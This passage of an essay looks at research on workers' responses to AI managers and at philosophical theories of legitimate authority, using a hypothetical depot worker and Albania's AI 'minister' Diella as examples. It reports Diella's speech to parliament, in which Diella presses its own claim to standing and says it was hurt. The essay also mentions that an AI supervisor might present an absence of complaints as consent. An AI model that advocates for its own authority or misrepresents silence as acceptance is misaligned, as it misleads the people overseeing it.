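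Participants in the other two experiments recalled or imagined being monitored. When 107 people recalled being monitored by an AI and by a person, they remembered less autonomy under the AI (d = 0.32) and a stronger wish to resist it (d = 0.31). In the largest experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where either an algorithm or a human analysed their calls. If the purpose was to evaluate them, they expected less autonomy under the algorithm (d = 0.30) and were slightly more inclined to quit, though the difference in inclination to quit could easily be due to chance. If the purpose was to give them feedback for their own development, neither difference appeared.

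In that experiment, the purpose of the monitoring mattered more than whether an algorithm or a human did it. On a seven-point scale, the intention to quit under an algorithm fell from 5.2 to 4.3 when the monitoring was for feedback, a much larger change than replacing the algorithm with a human produced. An employer that only relabels its monitoring "developmental" might not get the same result. The participants were imagining the feedback and had no reason to doubt its stated purpose, but workers would if their scores were later used to justify dismissing them.

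The University of Virginia's business school, Darden, describes five experiments by Roshni Raveendhran and colleagues on another effect, loss of status. In one, an algorithm told all participants to think up a name for a coffee shop and scored their suggestions, but some believed a human was managing them. Those who believed it was an AI felt lower in status and felt they were treated with less politeness, dignity and respect. Both groups still described the experience as positive overall.

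Participants in these experiments also gave lower status to other people who worked under an algorithm, and assumed that their work was simple or rote. A worker who complains that being placed under an AI is demeaning may therefore be accurately describing how others will see her, so the company can't dismiss her complaint as oversensitivity. Telling her that the AI works well doesn't address the complaint either. People trusted the algorithm more after working with a competent one, but the participants who felt their status fall had also worked with the algorithm.

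Li and Bitterly, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, report that workers trust AI managers less than human ones even when both make the same decisions. Part of their evidence comes from a survey of 400 food-delivery riders in two Chinese cities. Half worked under an algorithm alone, which assigned orders, punished delays with fines or suspensions and could end a rider's employment. The other half used the same app but also had human managers, who held daily check-ins, corrected unfair assignments and helped riders challenge penalties. Riders with human managers might well trust the arrangement more because those managers did useful things for them.

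The claim about identical decisions therefore depends on experiments in which only the manager's label changed. In one, 400 American employees imagined delivering food for an AI or a human regional manager. Li and Bitterly trace the lower trust in the AI to perceived benevolence, the belief that a manager cares about you. People may credit an AI with ability and integrity and still doubt that it cares. In further studies with over 1,500 employees, the gap mattered less for routine matters, such as ordinary requests for time off, and more in a crisis or when people felt that their control over their situation was threatened. The depot worker may see her move to unloading as such a threat, while the company sees it as routine.

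### Effort without anger

Two economic experiments give employers reason to be cautious about assuming that workers who resent an AI will work less, and that a fall in output therefore reveals resentment.

In *The impact of process automation on performance*, Strobel (2025) paired 254 online workers with 254 managers. Each worker started with 120 points, worth $1.20, and chose how many to give up as "effort". The manager received two points for each one given up. Workers who reached a threshold set by their manager earned a 120-point bonus. Under the ordinary process, the manager set the threshold after seeing the worker's effort. Under the automated process, the manager had to set it beforehand, and a fixed rule then determined who got the bonus.

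Workers chose about 62 points of effort under the ordinary process and 51 under the automated one. 81% called the automated process fair and 84% called the ordinary one fair, a difference well within chance. Workers were also not significantly less confident of getting the bonus under the automated process. Whether the manager or a random draw had chosen to automate made no clear difference, although workers who took automation as a personal slight should have minded the manager's choice more.

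The workers expected managers to set thresholds about 11 points lower under automation, perhaps to make up for the inflexible rule, and they adjusted their effort accordingly. In fact, the managers set much the same thresholds either way. The workers therefore most likely put in less effort because they misjudged what the job required, which a clear statement of the threshold could correct. No AI took part in this experiment, and its "automation" was a human decision made in advance. This limits how far the results apply to Luna, but it separates the effect of a rigid rule from the effect of having a machine in charge.

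In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025), 244 participants, nearly all students, did a dull task that took real effort. In five 90-second rounds, they dragged sliders to the midpoint of a line and earned a small payment for each one. In some rounds, they earned nothing unless they placed a minimum number correctly. Either their human manager decided whether to impose this minimum, or an algorithm decided for the manager.

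Workers placed about 2.4 more sliders, on an average of about 28, when a human imposed the minimum than when the human didn't. Their output didn't change when the algorithm imposed it. In a later game, workers could send points to the manager, who received triple the amount and could return a share. But those whom a human had controlled were less likely to send anything. Further analysis suggested that workers saw control by a human more negatively than control by an algorithm.

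The evidence for a difference in output is fairly weak. The difference appeared only when Dorner and Fellner-Röhling pooled all five rounds, and the contrast between human and algorithm was not statistically significant at the usual level. Human managers also chose when to impose the minimum, so the rounds with and without it may have differed in other ways. The "algorithm" was a coin toss, though participants didn't know that. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a manager who imposes a minimum shows that she is paying attention and that she doesn't quite trust you, and people respond to both. They seem to read much less into a machine's decision.

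Dismissal may produce a similar pattern. Strobel describes a laboratory experiment by Corgnet (2023) in which either a human or an algorithm dismissed one of two workers. Workers tended to react more negatively when the human dismissed them, though this depended on the task. Those who kept their jobs generally worked harder afterwards if a human had chosen them, but the difference was not statistically significant for most tasks.

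### The Minecraft workplace

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on AI managers and pay. It took place in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things from them. The 382 workers were experienced players, so they already had some idea of how good they were. Each had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe while a manager's avatar watched. After each round the manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. At the end of each round's work, workers reported how motivated they had been, and they also said how fair the evaluation seemed.

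Dong and colleagues randomly assigned the workers to four kinds of manager. The first was a human player who had done well in training. The second was a human player who saw an AI's recommendation before deciding. The third was that AI acting alone. It applied rules based on how quickly a worker completed the steps towards a pickaxe. The fourth was another AI, a decision tree trained on crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos. Workers under either human manager saw only that their manager was human.

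| Manager | Rated beginner / intermediate / advanced | Average pay per round | Felt fairness, compared with human manager | Motivation, compared with human manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% / 32% / 46% | 29 cents | – | – |
| Human with AI advice | 17% / 52% / 31% | 26 cents | −0.31 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Rule-based AI | 11% / 88% / 1% | 18 cents | No difference | −0.07 (not significant) |
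| Decision-tree AI | 47% / 52% / 1% | 11 cents | −0.41 | −0.14 |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers did, but its workers felt no less fairly treated and showed no measurable loss of motivation. The decision-tree AI paid about 60% less, and its workers scored lower on both perceived fairness and motivation. So people do not accept just any treatment from an AI. Dong and colleagues can't say whether the difference came from the size of the pay cut or from something about how the second AI judged people.

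Dong and colleagues explain the calm under the rule-based AI by how workers judged fairness. Under a human manager, fairness scores depended heavily on whether the rating was above, below or in line with the worker's opinion of herself. Under the rule-based AI, the gap in felt fairness between workers who did better than they expected and those who did worse was less than half as large. The researchers suggest that people see an algorithm's decision as objective and unintended, and so are less inclined to find disrespect in it. When a human delivered ratings shaped by the same AI's advice, fairness scores again followed the workers' expectations, which supports the idea that it matters who delivers the decision.

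Strawson's account of resentment would predict this result if workers see no will behind the AI's ratings. They would then also have nobody to thank for a good rating, which fits the flattened scores. But Dong and colleagues did not measure emotion. They inferred a "muted emotional response" from ratings of fairness, so the link to resentment is plausible but not established.

Another, simpler explanation for some of the calm is that many workers got the rating they expected. Before starting, 61% had called themselves intermediate, and the rule-based AI gave that rating 88% of the time. There was no clear evidence that this AI rated people below their own estimate more often than the human managers did. It mainly withheld the generous ratings that humans often gave. Workers couldn't easily miss a bonus they didn't know was available, and they had no way to talk to one another and compare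 pay.

The 40% difference in pay was also small in absolute terms. Over three rounds, workers under the rule-based AI earned about 33 cents less than those under a human. Every participant also received a fixed $7.80 for taking part, so the difference was roughly 4% of their total earnings. People might mind losing 40% of their wages even if they didn't mind losing 33 cents. The motivation result also doesn't rule out a real drop under the rule-based AI, possibly one as large as the drop under the decision tree.

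### Calm is not consent

Dong and colleagues call the danger "silent exploitation", a strong phrase for this experiment because nobody knows what the workers deserved. The human managers rated 46% of attempts as advanced, but only 31% of workers rated themselves that highly, so the managers may have been too generous. If workers had been paid according to their self-assessments, they would have averaged about 28 cents a round. The rule-based AI's 18 cents looks harsh by comparison, but self-assessment is not a reliable measure of skill.

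Employers learn about unfair treatment partly because it makes people angry. If people's sense of fairness responds only weakly to how an AI treats them, their calm is little evidence that it treats them well, whether or not the pay was fair. A company that replaces its foremen with an AI and then sees fewer grievances may have become fairer, or it may be just as unfair and receive fewer complaints. The experiments by Bigman and colleagues on sexist hiring by algorithms support the same conclusion.

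People who don't protest an AI's authority haven't necessarily consented to it. Consent requires knowing roughly what an arrangement involves and being able to refuse it. The Minecraft workers knew that an AI was rating them, but not that a human would probably have paid them more. Real workers may know all about the arrangement and, without having agreed that an AI should be in charge of them, keep quiet because they need the job, see no use in complaining to a machine, or, like the contented employee at Andon Market, barely feel its authority.

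A company therefore has to check the AI's treatment of people directly, for instance by having human managers independently rate a sample of the same work and comparing their ratings with the AI's. Dong and colleagues also want auditors to test whether a system suppresses the reactions that usually limit exploitation. An AI supervisor can truthfully tell whoever appointed it that nobody has complained this month, but it shouldn't present that as evidence that the staff accept its authority.

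Resentment of an AI does not prove that the AI has treated anyone worse than a human would have. Schlund and Zitek's students received the same message at the same moment whether it seemed to come from an AI or a human, yet they criticised the AI far more.

People complained about Schlund and Zitek's imaginary AI but put up with a real one in Minecraft that cost them money, perhaps because of what each one did. The first interrupted people during creative work to tell them they were falling short, regardless of what they had written. The second watched in silence, applied a rule to a task with a clear goal, and gave most people a respectable rating. If that is right, an AI's manner and the kind of work it judges can affect resentment more than the money people lose. An employer could then reduce resentment by making the AI less intrusive, without treating anyone better.

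### From averages to one worker

Suppose that when the worker puts down her scanner, the depot's AI has access to all of this research, including the finding that people on average prefer humans for personal judgments, with an effect size of 0.50. That is a respectable effect for psychology, but the scores people give humans and AIs still overlap a great deal. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging a human gives a more favourable answer than a randomly chosen person judging an AI about 64% of the time.

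Workers differed just as clearly in Strobel's experiment, where each chose an effort level for both processes. Between 51% and 63% of workers, depending on the version, chose the same level for both. A minority accounted for the whole average drop in effort under automation, and 7% worked harder under it. Even in Schlund and Zitek's second experiment, more than two thirds of the students under the supposed AI did not criticize it.

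Average results are most useful before anyone has objected. They give the company reason to expect more trouble over appraisals than over rotas, and some workers to feel that the arrangement lowers their standing. They also suggest that it may be worth trying to give people some control over an algorithm's role, since much of the criticism that Schlund and Zitek recorded stemmed from loss of autonomy. Once a worker has said what she objects to, her own words are much better evidence about her than an average of other people's responses.

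The AI should be especially wary of deciding that the depot worker has "algorithm aversion". In the experiments that gave the term its meaning, participants wanted accurate forecasts and lost money by rejecting the better forecaster, so it was reasonable to call their choice a mistake. But the depot worker isn't choosing a forecaster, and she can believe that the AI allocates work better than any dispatcher and still think it has no business directing her. If the AI calls this a bias, it assumes that accuracy is all that matters in a supervisor, which she disputes.

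The AI should not assume that someone who resents its authority will get used to it. Average aversion has fallen since 2020, but that finding comes from comparing different people in different studies, and none of the experiments on AI managers followed anyone for longer than a single session. Experience may well reassure someone who distrusts the AI's competence, but there is less reason to expect it to reassure someone who feels demeaned.

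The methods behind these averages add to the uncertainty. In the data Zehnle and colleagues pooled, only about 5% of the effects came from field settings, and in 90% of cases participants responded to text alone. Someone who reads a paragraph about an AI manager is reacting to the idea of one, and Dong and colleagues note that the idea can be more off-putting than the experience. Short laboratory tasks, on the other hand, may understate how much people would dislike working under an AI. Participants know they will be free within the hour, they have no colleagues to compare experiences with, and a bad rating costs them pennies. Small slights that mean little in a 40-minute study could add up over a year.

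Unlike today's AI supervisors, the machines in these studies also could not discuss a decision with the person it affected. They included a coin toss, a Zoom account and a decision tree. A worker can argue with Luna, which might make its authority easier to bear. It might also make its slights feel more personal, as slights from more humanlike robots did in the experiment by Yam and colleagues.

Researchers in these experiments measured trust, effort, status, autonomy and perceived fairness, none of which is the same as believing that an AI is entitled to give orders.

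## Whether an AI can have legitimate authority

Writers use "legitimacy" for two things that are easy to confuse. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those subject to an authority, that it is entitled to direct them. Justified legitimacy is the entitlement itself. Even if all 200 workers at a depot believed that an AI was entitled to direct them, they could be wrong. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the word for what the governed believe, while most political philosophers use it for the entitlement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) uses a separate term, "de facto" authority, for a state that people generally obey because they think it has a right to rule, whether or not it does.

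An AI can have perceived legitimacy without justified legitimacy. Suppose the depot's AI gives extra unloading to anyone who has asked about joining a union. Nobody notices, so the workers still think that the turns are fair and that the AI is entitled to set them, but it has no right to give those orders.

People also sometimes reject authority that is legitimate. If a league appoints a qualified referee who calls every match fairly, and one team refuses to accept her decisions because she is a woman, she is still entitled to referee that team's matches.

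It is harder to say whether an AI could be in the referee's position. *Should OneQuadrillionOwls be worried?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, imagines an AI that gains power by being effective and then faces people who dislike it "because of what you are". Abiri also thinks that a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown crisis of legitimacy. But these cases resemble the referee's only if governing well is enough to entitle an AI to govern. Abiri's real-world example is social media, which gave far more people a way to publish, yet the public still asked, perhaps rightly, why a handful of firms should set the rules.

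The depot worker's refusal shows that she doesn't regard the AI as legitimate. But neither her refusal nor her colleagues' compliance settles whether the AI has a right to direct her. That depends on what gives anyone a right to direct anyone else.

### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed what Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to another's. His answer is that a legitimate authority does its subjects a service, by helping them do what they already have reason to do. The theory has five parts:

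1. An authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people it directs (the dependence thesis).
2. It normally has authority over someone if she is likely to act more in line with those reasons by treating its orders as binding than by working things out herself (the normal justification thesis).
3. A binding order replaces some of her own reasons for and against the action, instead of joining them on the scales (the pre-emption thesis).
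4. None of this applies where it matters more that she decide for herself than that she decide well (the independence condition).
5. She must be able to know that the authority meets these conditions (the knowability condition).

Pre-emption is the least intuitive part. Suppose the AI picks the best area for a worker on 90 shifts out of 100, and she would pick it herself on 70. If she always follows the AI, she is in the best area on 90 shifts. If she follows it only when she agrees with it, she is acting on her own judgment every time, and she is in the best area on only 70. She benefits from the AI's better judgment only if she also follows orders that look wrong to her.

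Critics object that ignoring the facts of the case in front of you can't be rational. Raz replies that people should watch for clear mistakes and otherwise follow the rule. A worker whose scanner assigns her to unload a lorry that has already left can notice the mistake without thinking through every other assignment.

Under the theory, authority extends only to particular people in particular matters. An AI could have authority over a new recruit but not over a colleague who knows the sorting machine better than it does. It could also have authority over where both of them work but not over how they lift things.

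### How far the depot's AI could pass

The AI has a good case for authority over assignments. The worker who put her scanner down has taken on the job, her colleagues depend on her, and she has reason to do her share of the heavy work. But she can't see from the sorting belt how many lorries are waiting or whose turn it is. If 200 people each went where they thought best, some areas would be empty and others crowded. Raz considers the ability to coordinate people a major factor, if not the main one, in the legitimacy of political authorities, and it seems at least as important in a depot.

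Whether following the AI helps her act on her own reasons depends on the goal the company has given it. If it maximises parcels per hour and ignores injuries, following it may be better for the company but worse for her. Her contract gives her some reason to help the company meet its targets, but none to ruin her shoulder. An AI that takes account of injuries and spreads the heavy work evenly has a much stronger claim to her obedience than a faster one that doesn't.

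Even then, its orders would not override everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manager whose authority covers only employees' duties at work. An employee may not refuse the manager's order because another task would be more efficient, but may refuse if the task is dangerous or immoral. So the worker should not refuse merely because she thinks sorting needs her more, but she may refuse if the loading dock is covered in ice.

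The independence condition rules out some orders that the AI might be very good at giving. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, government psychologists could direct a man to better friendships than he would choose for himself, but it is still better that he choose. The AI's records at the depot might likewise show which colleagues the worker would get on with, but the AI would have no legitimate authority to tell her whom to eat lunch with. The condition doesn't rule out moving her from sorting to unloading, because that is not a choice she needs to make for herself, and she didn't make it under the human dispatcher either.

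It is harder to meet the condition that she be able to know all this. According to Kirby, Raz's writings conflict on whether subjects must actually believe that an authority meets the other conditions. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises the service conception on the basis of the knowability condition. This condition is even harder to meet when nobody fully understands how the AI works. Still, the worker doesn't need to inspect the model, because the company could show her how many lorries have left late, how evenly the AI has shared out the unloading, and how many people have been hurt, compared with the same figures under the dispatcher.

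Dismissals leave no such record, because when a company dismisses someone on an AI's recommendation, nobody finds out how she would have done if she had stayed. The company can check whether the AI treats similar cases alike, but it will struggle to show that the AI judges people's futures better than they or their managers do. So on Raz's account, a competent AI could probably have legitimate authority over shifts and bays, but its claim to authority over appraisals and dismissals would be weaker.

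Raz's conditions don't require the authority to be human. The worker accepts that the AI assigns work well, so on Raz's account she is mistaken about its right to direct her. To dispute that right, she needs a reason to think competence isn't enough.

### Darwall's objection

Stephen Darwall argues that to have authority over someone is to have the standing to demand that she do something and to hold her accountable if she doesn't. His example is a financial adviser whose client would do better to follow all his instructions. The client may be foolish to ignore the adviser, but she hasn't wronged him, and he can't demand that she obey. So an adviser can pass Raz's test without having authority.

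In *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Star and Delmas (2011) discuss Darwall's example of a talking alarm clock that says "You must get out of bed now!" Its owner might do well to treat this as an order, but the clock has no standing to command him, and nobody can blame him for disobeying it. Darwall thinks the same would be true if the owner hired a person to say it instead.

Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that Raz offers the wrong kind of reasons. If someone pays you to believe that it will rain, you have a reason to want the belief but no evidence of rain. Similarly, the benefits of treating something as an authority are a reason to treat it as one, but they don't make it one.

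Raz replies that a duty to follow someone's directives need not include that person's right to demand obedience. He thinks the adviser lacks authority for other reasons. The advice applies only if the client wants to make money, which she is free not to want, and how she arranges her life may be something she should decide for herself. Star and Delmas go further, arguing that a life coach who reliably knows what is best for you, and whom you have good reason to trust, would have real authority over when you get up. If so, they see no reason why an alarm clock couldn't have the same authority.

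They are probably right that the alarm clock gives its owner a good reason to get up, and perhaps even a reason to stop debating it. But if that is all "authority" means, it doesn't capture what the depot worker is disputing. At work, unlike with an alarm clock, people expect her to answer for a refusal, and she wants to know whom she answers to.

The encyclopedia discusses a harder case for Raz, which Thomas Christiano adapted from Bernard Williams. George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would run it worse than anyone else they might appoint. By following their orders, he does what he has most reason to do, which is slow the factory down. Raz's test then seems to give the Nazis authority over George, which is absurd. One remedy is to require that the authority belong to a minimally just system. Another, which Nathan Adams proposes,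 is to require that the authority be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with giving orders.

A current AI might be trustworthy in its assignments, but it probably does not recognise a responsibility in the sense Adams needs, for much the same reasons Tollon gives for exempting AI from resentment. If legitimate authority requires the supervisor itself to have standing, the depot's AI does not have legitimate authority.

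An order can bind people even when it comes through something with no standing of its own. A driver who runs a red light answers to other road users and to the state that installed the light, not to the light itself. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe something similar in organisations, where delegation and rules can lead people to treat a machine's outputs as authoritative in practice, even though the machine has no human understanding of its role. A company could also pass on a right to give orders in this way, if it has one.

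On this view, the worker owes the AI nothing, but she may owe it to the company and her colleagues to go where the AI sends her. Darwall's theory also requires people who make demands of one another to treat each other as free and rational, and each can make claims in return. The company therefore can't hold her accountable for refusing an order unless someone is accountable to her for the order itself. The AI has authority from the company only as long as the company can be held to account.

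### Who authorised it, and for what reasons

But the company can lend only a right it has, and it isn't obvious that it can lend this one to a machine. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, separates three questions about any exercise of power: whether its aims justify it, whether those who hold it follow proper procedures, and whether they are the right people to hold it. Good results are relevant only to the first question. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he holds that the right people must exercise power, with authority that comes from those it serves.

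Lazar adds a requirement of publicity, which Abiri summarises as a duty to give people reasons sufficient for a reasonable person to determine that they are governed legitimately. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar argues that showing someone that a decision was permissible isn't enough, because this leaves out how the decision was made and who had the right to make it. In *Lecture I* (2024), he doubts that the most powerful AI systems could meet the requirement, because they are "deeply, fundamentally inscrutable". He also asks on what basis AI laboratories think anyone has democratically authorised them to build such systems.

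Lazar allows an exception for some medical uses, where randomised trials can measure how accurate a machine's guidance is. We can accept guidance we don't understand because we can see that it works. He doesn't think the exception extends very far, but the depot's assignments may be close enough to qualify, since the company can easily count late lorries and injuries.

The objection that an AI is inscrutable is also weaker than it looks when the alternative is a human, because nobody can inspect a dispatcher's brain either, and dispatchers sometimes invent their reasons afterwards. But people can ask a dispatcher for a rule to check his decisions against. Abiri thinks an AI's operators can provide something similar without explaining every output, by publishing stable rules, giving short reasons for important decisions, and letting people contest the results. If the depot's rule is that nobody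 unloads for a second shift until everyone fit to do so has done one, the worker can check whether the AI followed it, even if she doesn't know how the model works.

The demand for authorisation is harder to meet, but it may also exclude most human managers. If a supervisor's authority must come from the people supervised, a human dispatcher whom nobody elected lacks it too, and the worker has no special complaint about AI. Lazar's argument mainly concerns the kind of power that governments and large platforms hold, and he considers the objection that many AI systems lack it.

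An employer would more naturally appeal to consent. The worker agreed to follow management's instructions when she took the job, and she has stayed since the AI arrived. David Hume rejected a similar argument about citizens by comparing them to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man hasn't consented to the captain's rule merely because he doesn't jump into the sea. Defenders of tacit consent answer that people often bind themselves to avoid something terrible, as when they buy health insurance, and nobody thinks those agreements are void.

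The philosopher A. John Simmons proposes that silence counts as consent only if everyone understands that it does, people know how and when to object, objecting is easy, and the consequences of objecting aren't too severe. A company that announces an AI supervisor a month ahead, invites objections and offers other work to those who refuse comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a company that installs one over a weekend doesn't. Applicants to Andon Market who didn't know that Luna was an AI can't have consented to working under one.

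*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) argues that, for public power, individual consent is not enough. Governments must also authorise such systems through institutions in which the governed take part, and communities should be able to refuse them, according to the paper. Democratic theorists would add that someone who loses a fair vote normally has a duty to accept the result, because defying it means claiming more say than her fellow citizens have. Nobody asked the depot's workers whether they wanted the AI in charge. If they had voted for it, the woman who put down her scanner would have a weaker case, because she would be setting her own judgment above that of colleagues with an equal say.

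John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) explains why even a vote might not permanently settle whether an AI's authority is legitimate. Danaher models his argument against algocracy, or rule by algorithm, on David Estlund's objection that experts aren't entitled to rule just because they know better. He argues that public decisions need procedures that people can understand and take part in. If algorithms make better decisions by methods people can't follow, people may play a smaller part in those decisions as the results improve. Danaher considers resisting such systems and finding ways for people to keep up with them, but he doubts that either will work without giving up other things we value.

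He is writing about public decisions, and a parcel rota is very different from legislation. The workers can understand the rota's purpose and its rule, and they could vote to change both. The threat becomes more serious if the AI also starts rewriting the rule, because the workers could then approve only the results.

### Being placed beneath a machine

Some people would object to working under an AI even if everyone had voted for it, because they find it demeaning. Niko Kolodny's theory of social hierarchy is the most developed attempt to explain what is wrong with being placed beneath someone. Kolodny (2022), in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*, suggests that many common political convictions rest on a claim against being inferior "to another natural individual". According to Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, Kolodny thinks that such hierarchies consist of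 untempered differences in power, authority and regard. The state is a problem, for example, because without "the robes and badges" its officials are just other people.

Tempering factors make a difference of rank less objectionable, or even harmless. It helps if a superior's power covers only a few matters, or if people can easily escape it. With states, which people can't easily escape, it helps if the power serves an impersonal purpose, officials have no more discretion than that purpose requires, and everyone has an equal opportunity to influence their decisions.

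This seems to offer an easy reply to the depot worker. The AI isn't a natural person, so it has no rank and she can't be beneath it, just as a driver isn't beneath a traffic light. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues that if freedom and equality require the absence of human domination and hierarchy, replacing officials' discretion with automated systems promotes both. A benefit claimant, for example, no longer depends on a clerk's mood.

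The reply is right about the AI, but it leaves out the people involved. Sharp describes Kolodny's principle of supersession, which holds that if one party controls how a second uses its power over a third, the third is subordinate to the first. The depot's workers are therefore subordinate to whoever controls the AI. When the company replaced its dispatchers, it removed people who could soften instructions from above and gave the few managers who set the AI's goals more direct control over the workers. An automated system reduces hierarchy only if the people who write its rules are under some control, preferably with the workers having a say.

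An AI that holds no rank can also change the ranks of the people around it. In the experiments that Darden describes, participants gave lower status to people who worked under an algorithm. In Kolodny's terms, this is a difference in regard between natural persons. If the office staff at the delivery company have human managers and only the depot floor workers answer to an AI, the floor workers can reasonably say that the company has placed them beneath the office staff.

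Sharp questions the whole approach because Kolodny treats the claim against inferiority as basic and doesn't say which interests it protects. Readers who don't already share the conviction may remain unmoved. The worker's complaint doesn't depend on resolving this doubt, because lower status does familiar harm by reducing respect from others and chances of promotion. The complaint also suggests a test the company could apply. If the managers would be content to have the same AI assign their own work on the same terms, the arrangement is less likely to be a mark of low rank.

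### The charge of prejudice

So far, the burden of justification has been on those who want an AI in charge. Some of them would instead have the worker justify her refusal to accept its authority, which they call a prejudice. An AI system made roughly that argument to a parliament on 18 September 2025.

Diella began as a virtual assistant on Albania's public services website. Prime Minister Edi Rama named it a minister in September 2025 and promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Its avatar then addressed parliament for three minutes. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, Rama gave it part of his own speaking time because that was the only way it could address the chamber.

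DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Diella told lawmakers, "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function." Semini's *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (2025) quotes Diella's claim that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" but of duties, accountability and transparency. Koha reports that Diella also said people had called it unconstitutional because it was not human, and that this had hurt it on behalf of the citizens it had served.

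Opposition lawmakers banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. Diella's origin was only one of their complaints. They also believed the government would use the system to hide corruption, though Semini notes that they did not explain how. They disputed the May election that had produced the parliament and protested that the governing party had cut short the debate. Much of this was distrust of the people behind the system, which a speech about flesh and blood does not address.

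The argument in the speech still deserves an answer, and it is easier to assess when set out in steps:

1. It is wrong to reject an authority because of a trait that is irrelevant to its role.
2. Being an AI is irrelevant to the role.
3. So it is wrong to reject an authority because it is an AI.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Whether being an AI is irrelevant depends on what the role includes. If the depot supervisor's role is only to work out who should go where, it hardly matters whether a person or an AI does it. If the role also includes answering for the order, facing the person it injures and losing something if it was reckless, being an AI matters a lot, because no current AI can do these things. The Albanian lawyer Sokol Hazizaj made this point about ministers, telling DW that a minister is accountable to citizens and that no algorithm can be.

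DW also reports that Albania's constitution requires members of the government to be natural persons. That answers the legal claim in Diella's speech, but a legal requirement can still be prejudiced, like the laws that once kept women out of public office. This requirement is defensible because voters and courts need someone they can hold responsible.

The comparison with rejecting a boss for her race or sex fails here. A woman can do everything a supervisor's role requires, including answer for her decisions, so a man who refuses to work for her because of her sex has no relevant reason. The depot worker may have one, because an AI may not be able to answer for its decisions.

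The comparison also misidentifies who is wronged. Rejecting a woman because she is a woman wrongs her and helps keep other women in a lower position. Sharp notes that Kolodny explains the wrong of discrimination in the same way as other claims against inferiority, which only natural persons hold. If an AI has no interests, refusing to work under it does not wrong the AI. The first premise is therefore too broad, since rejecting a calculator because it is green would be silly but not discriminatory.

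The charge of prejudice is partly right. A worker who assumes that the AI gets things wrong because machines always do, and who won't look at a record that shows otherwise, is reasoning as a prejudiced person does. She may also be treating her colleagues unfairly if they have to do her share of the unloading. But her mistake is about the facts, and telling her that she has insulted the AI doesn't help. Someone who accepts that the AI is accurate and asks who is accountable for it isn't making this mistake.

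The argument would change if AI systems had moral status, meaning that their interests mattered for their own sake. Contempt for an AI could then wrong it, and refusing to consider one for a role it could fill might be unjust. But moral status alone would not entitle it to give orders. Children have moral status, but nobody has to accept them as managers, and most competent adults have no authority over one another either. An AI would also need to be able to answer for what it did, and someone would still have to authorise it.

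If the AI had moral status, the worker's case would be stronger in one respect. The reply that she can't be beneath an AI depends on the AI not being anyone. If it were someone, she would be under the power of another being with its own interests, and Kolodny's concern, or a natural extension of it, would apply directly. A defender of AI supervisors can't comfortably say both that the AI is a victim of prejudice and that nobody is above the worker. Diella came close to this in its speech when the avatar spoke of being hurt and then, according to Semini, reassured lawmakers that it had "no personal ambition or interests".

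### A right to a human decision

Even if the refusal isn't mere prejudice, people may not have a general right to have humans decide about them. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines this question for governments' use of machine learning to allocate benefits and burdens among individuals. Huq considers whether the right could rest on accuracy, on people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, on the need for reasoned and individual treatment, or on harm to third parties, and concludes that none of these justifies a general right. Humans also make errors, hide their reasons and lump people together, sometimes more than a machine would.

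Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. People could enforce this right in court, and it would address problems such as bias and unfair procedure. Roughly, a system is well calibrated if the probabilities it predicts match how often the events happen. If it gives each person in a group a 20% chance of missing a court date, about 20% of the group will miss it.

One reply is that Huq looks for decisions that humans make better, when what matters is who makes them. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson had argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy those who judge others should be open to judgment too. A judge or juror could one day be put on trial, but no machine will be. This difference is real but matters less at the depot, where the workers accepted the old dispatcher's orders even though he was never going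 to unload lorries.

One can also accept most of Huq's critique and still side with the worker. A calibrated decision answers an objection to the decision, but she objects to the AI's authority. The arguments that support her don't establish a right to a human decision either. Darwall's point about standing and Lazar's about authorisation require people who are entitled to set up the arrangement and who answer for it, but they don't require a person to choose who unloads each lorry. So she can reasonably insist that a human answer for the AI's orders, but her case is much weaker if she insists that a human give every one of them.

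### The ruling on Diella

Albania's Constitutional Court had an opportunity to say whether an AI can hold public authority when 39 lawmakers from the opposition Democratic Party challenged the appointment of Diella, an AI "virtual minister". They objected to parts of two presidential decrees from September 2025 that made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new kind of ministry and giving the prime minister duties that neither the constitution nor the law provides for.

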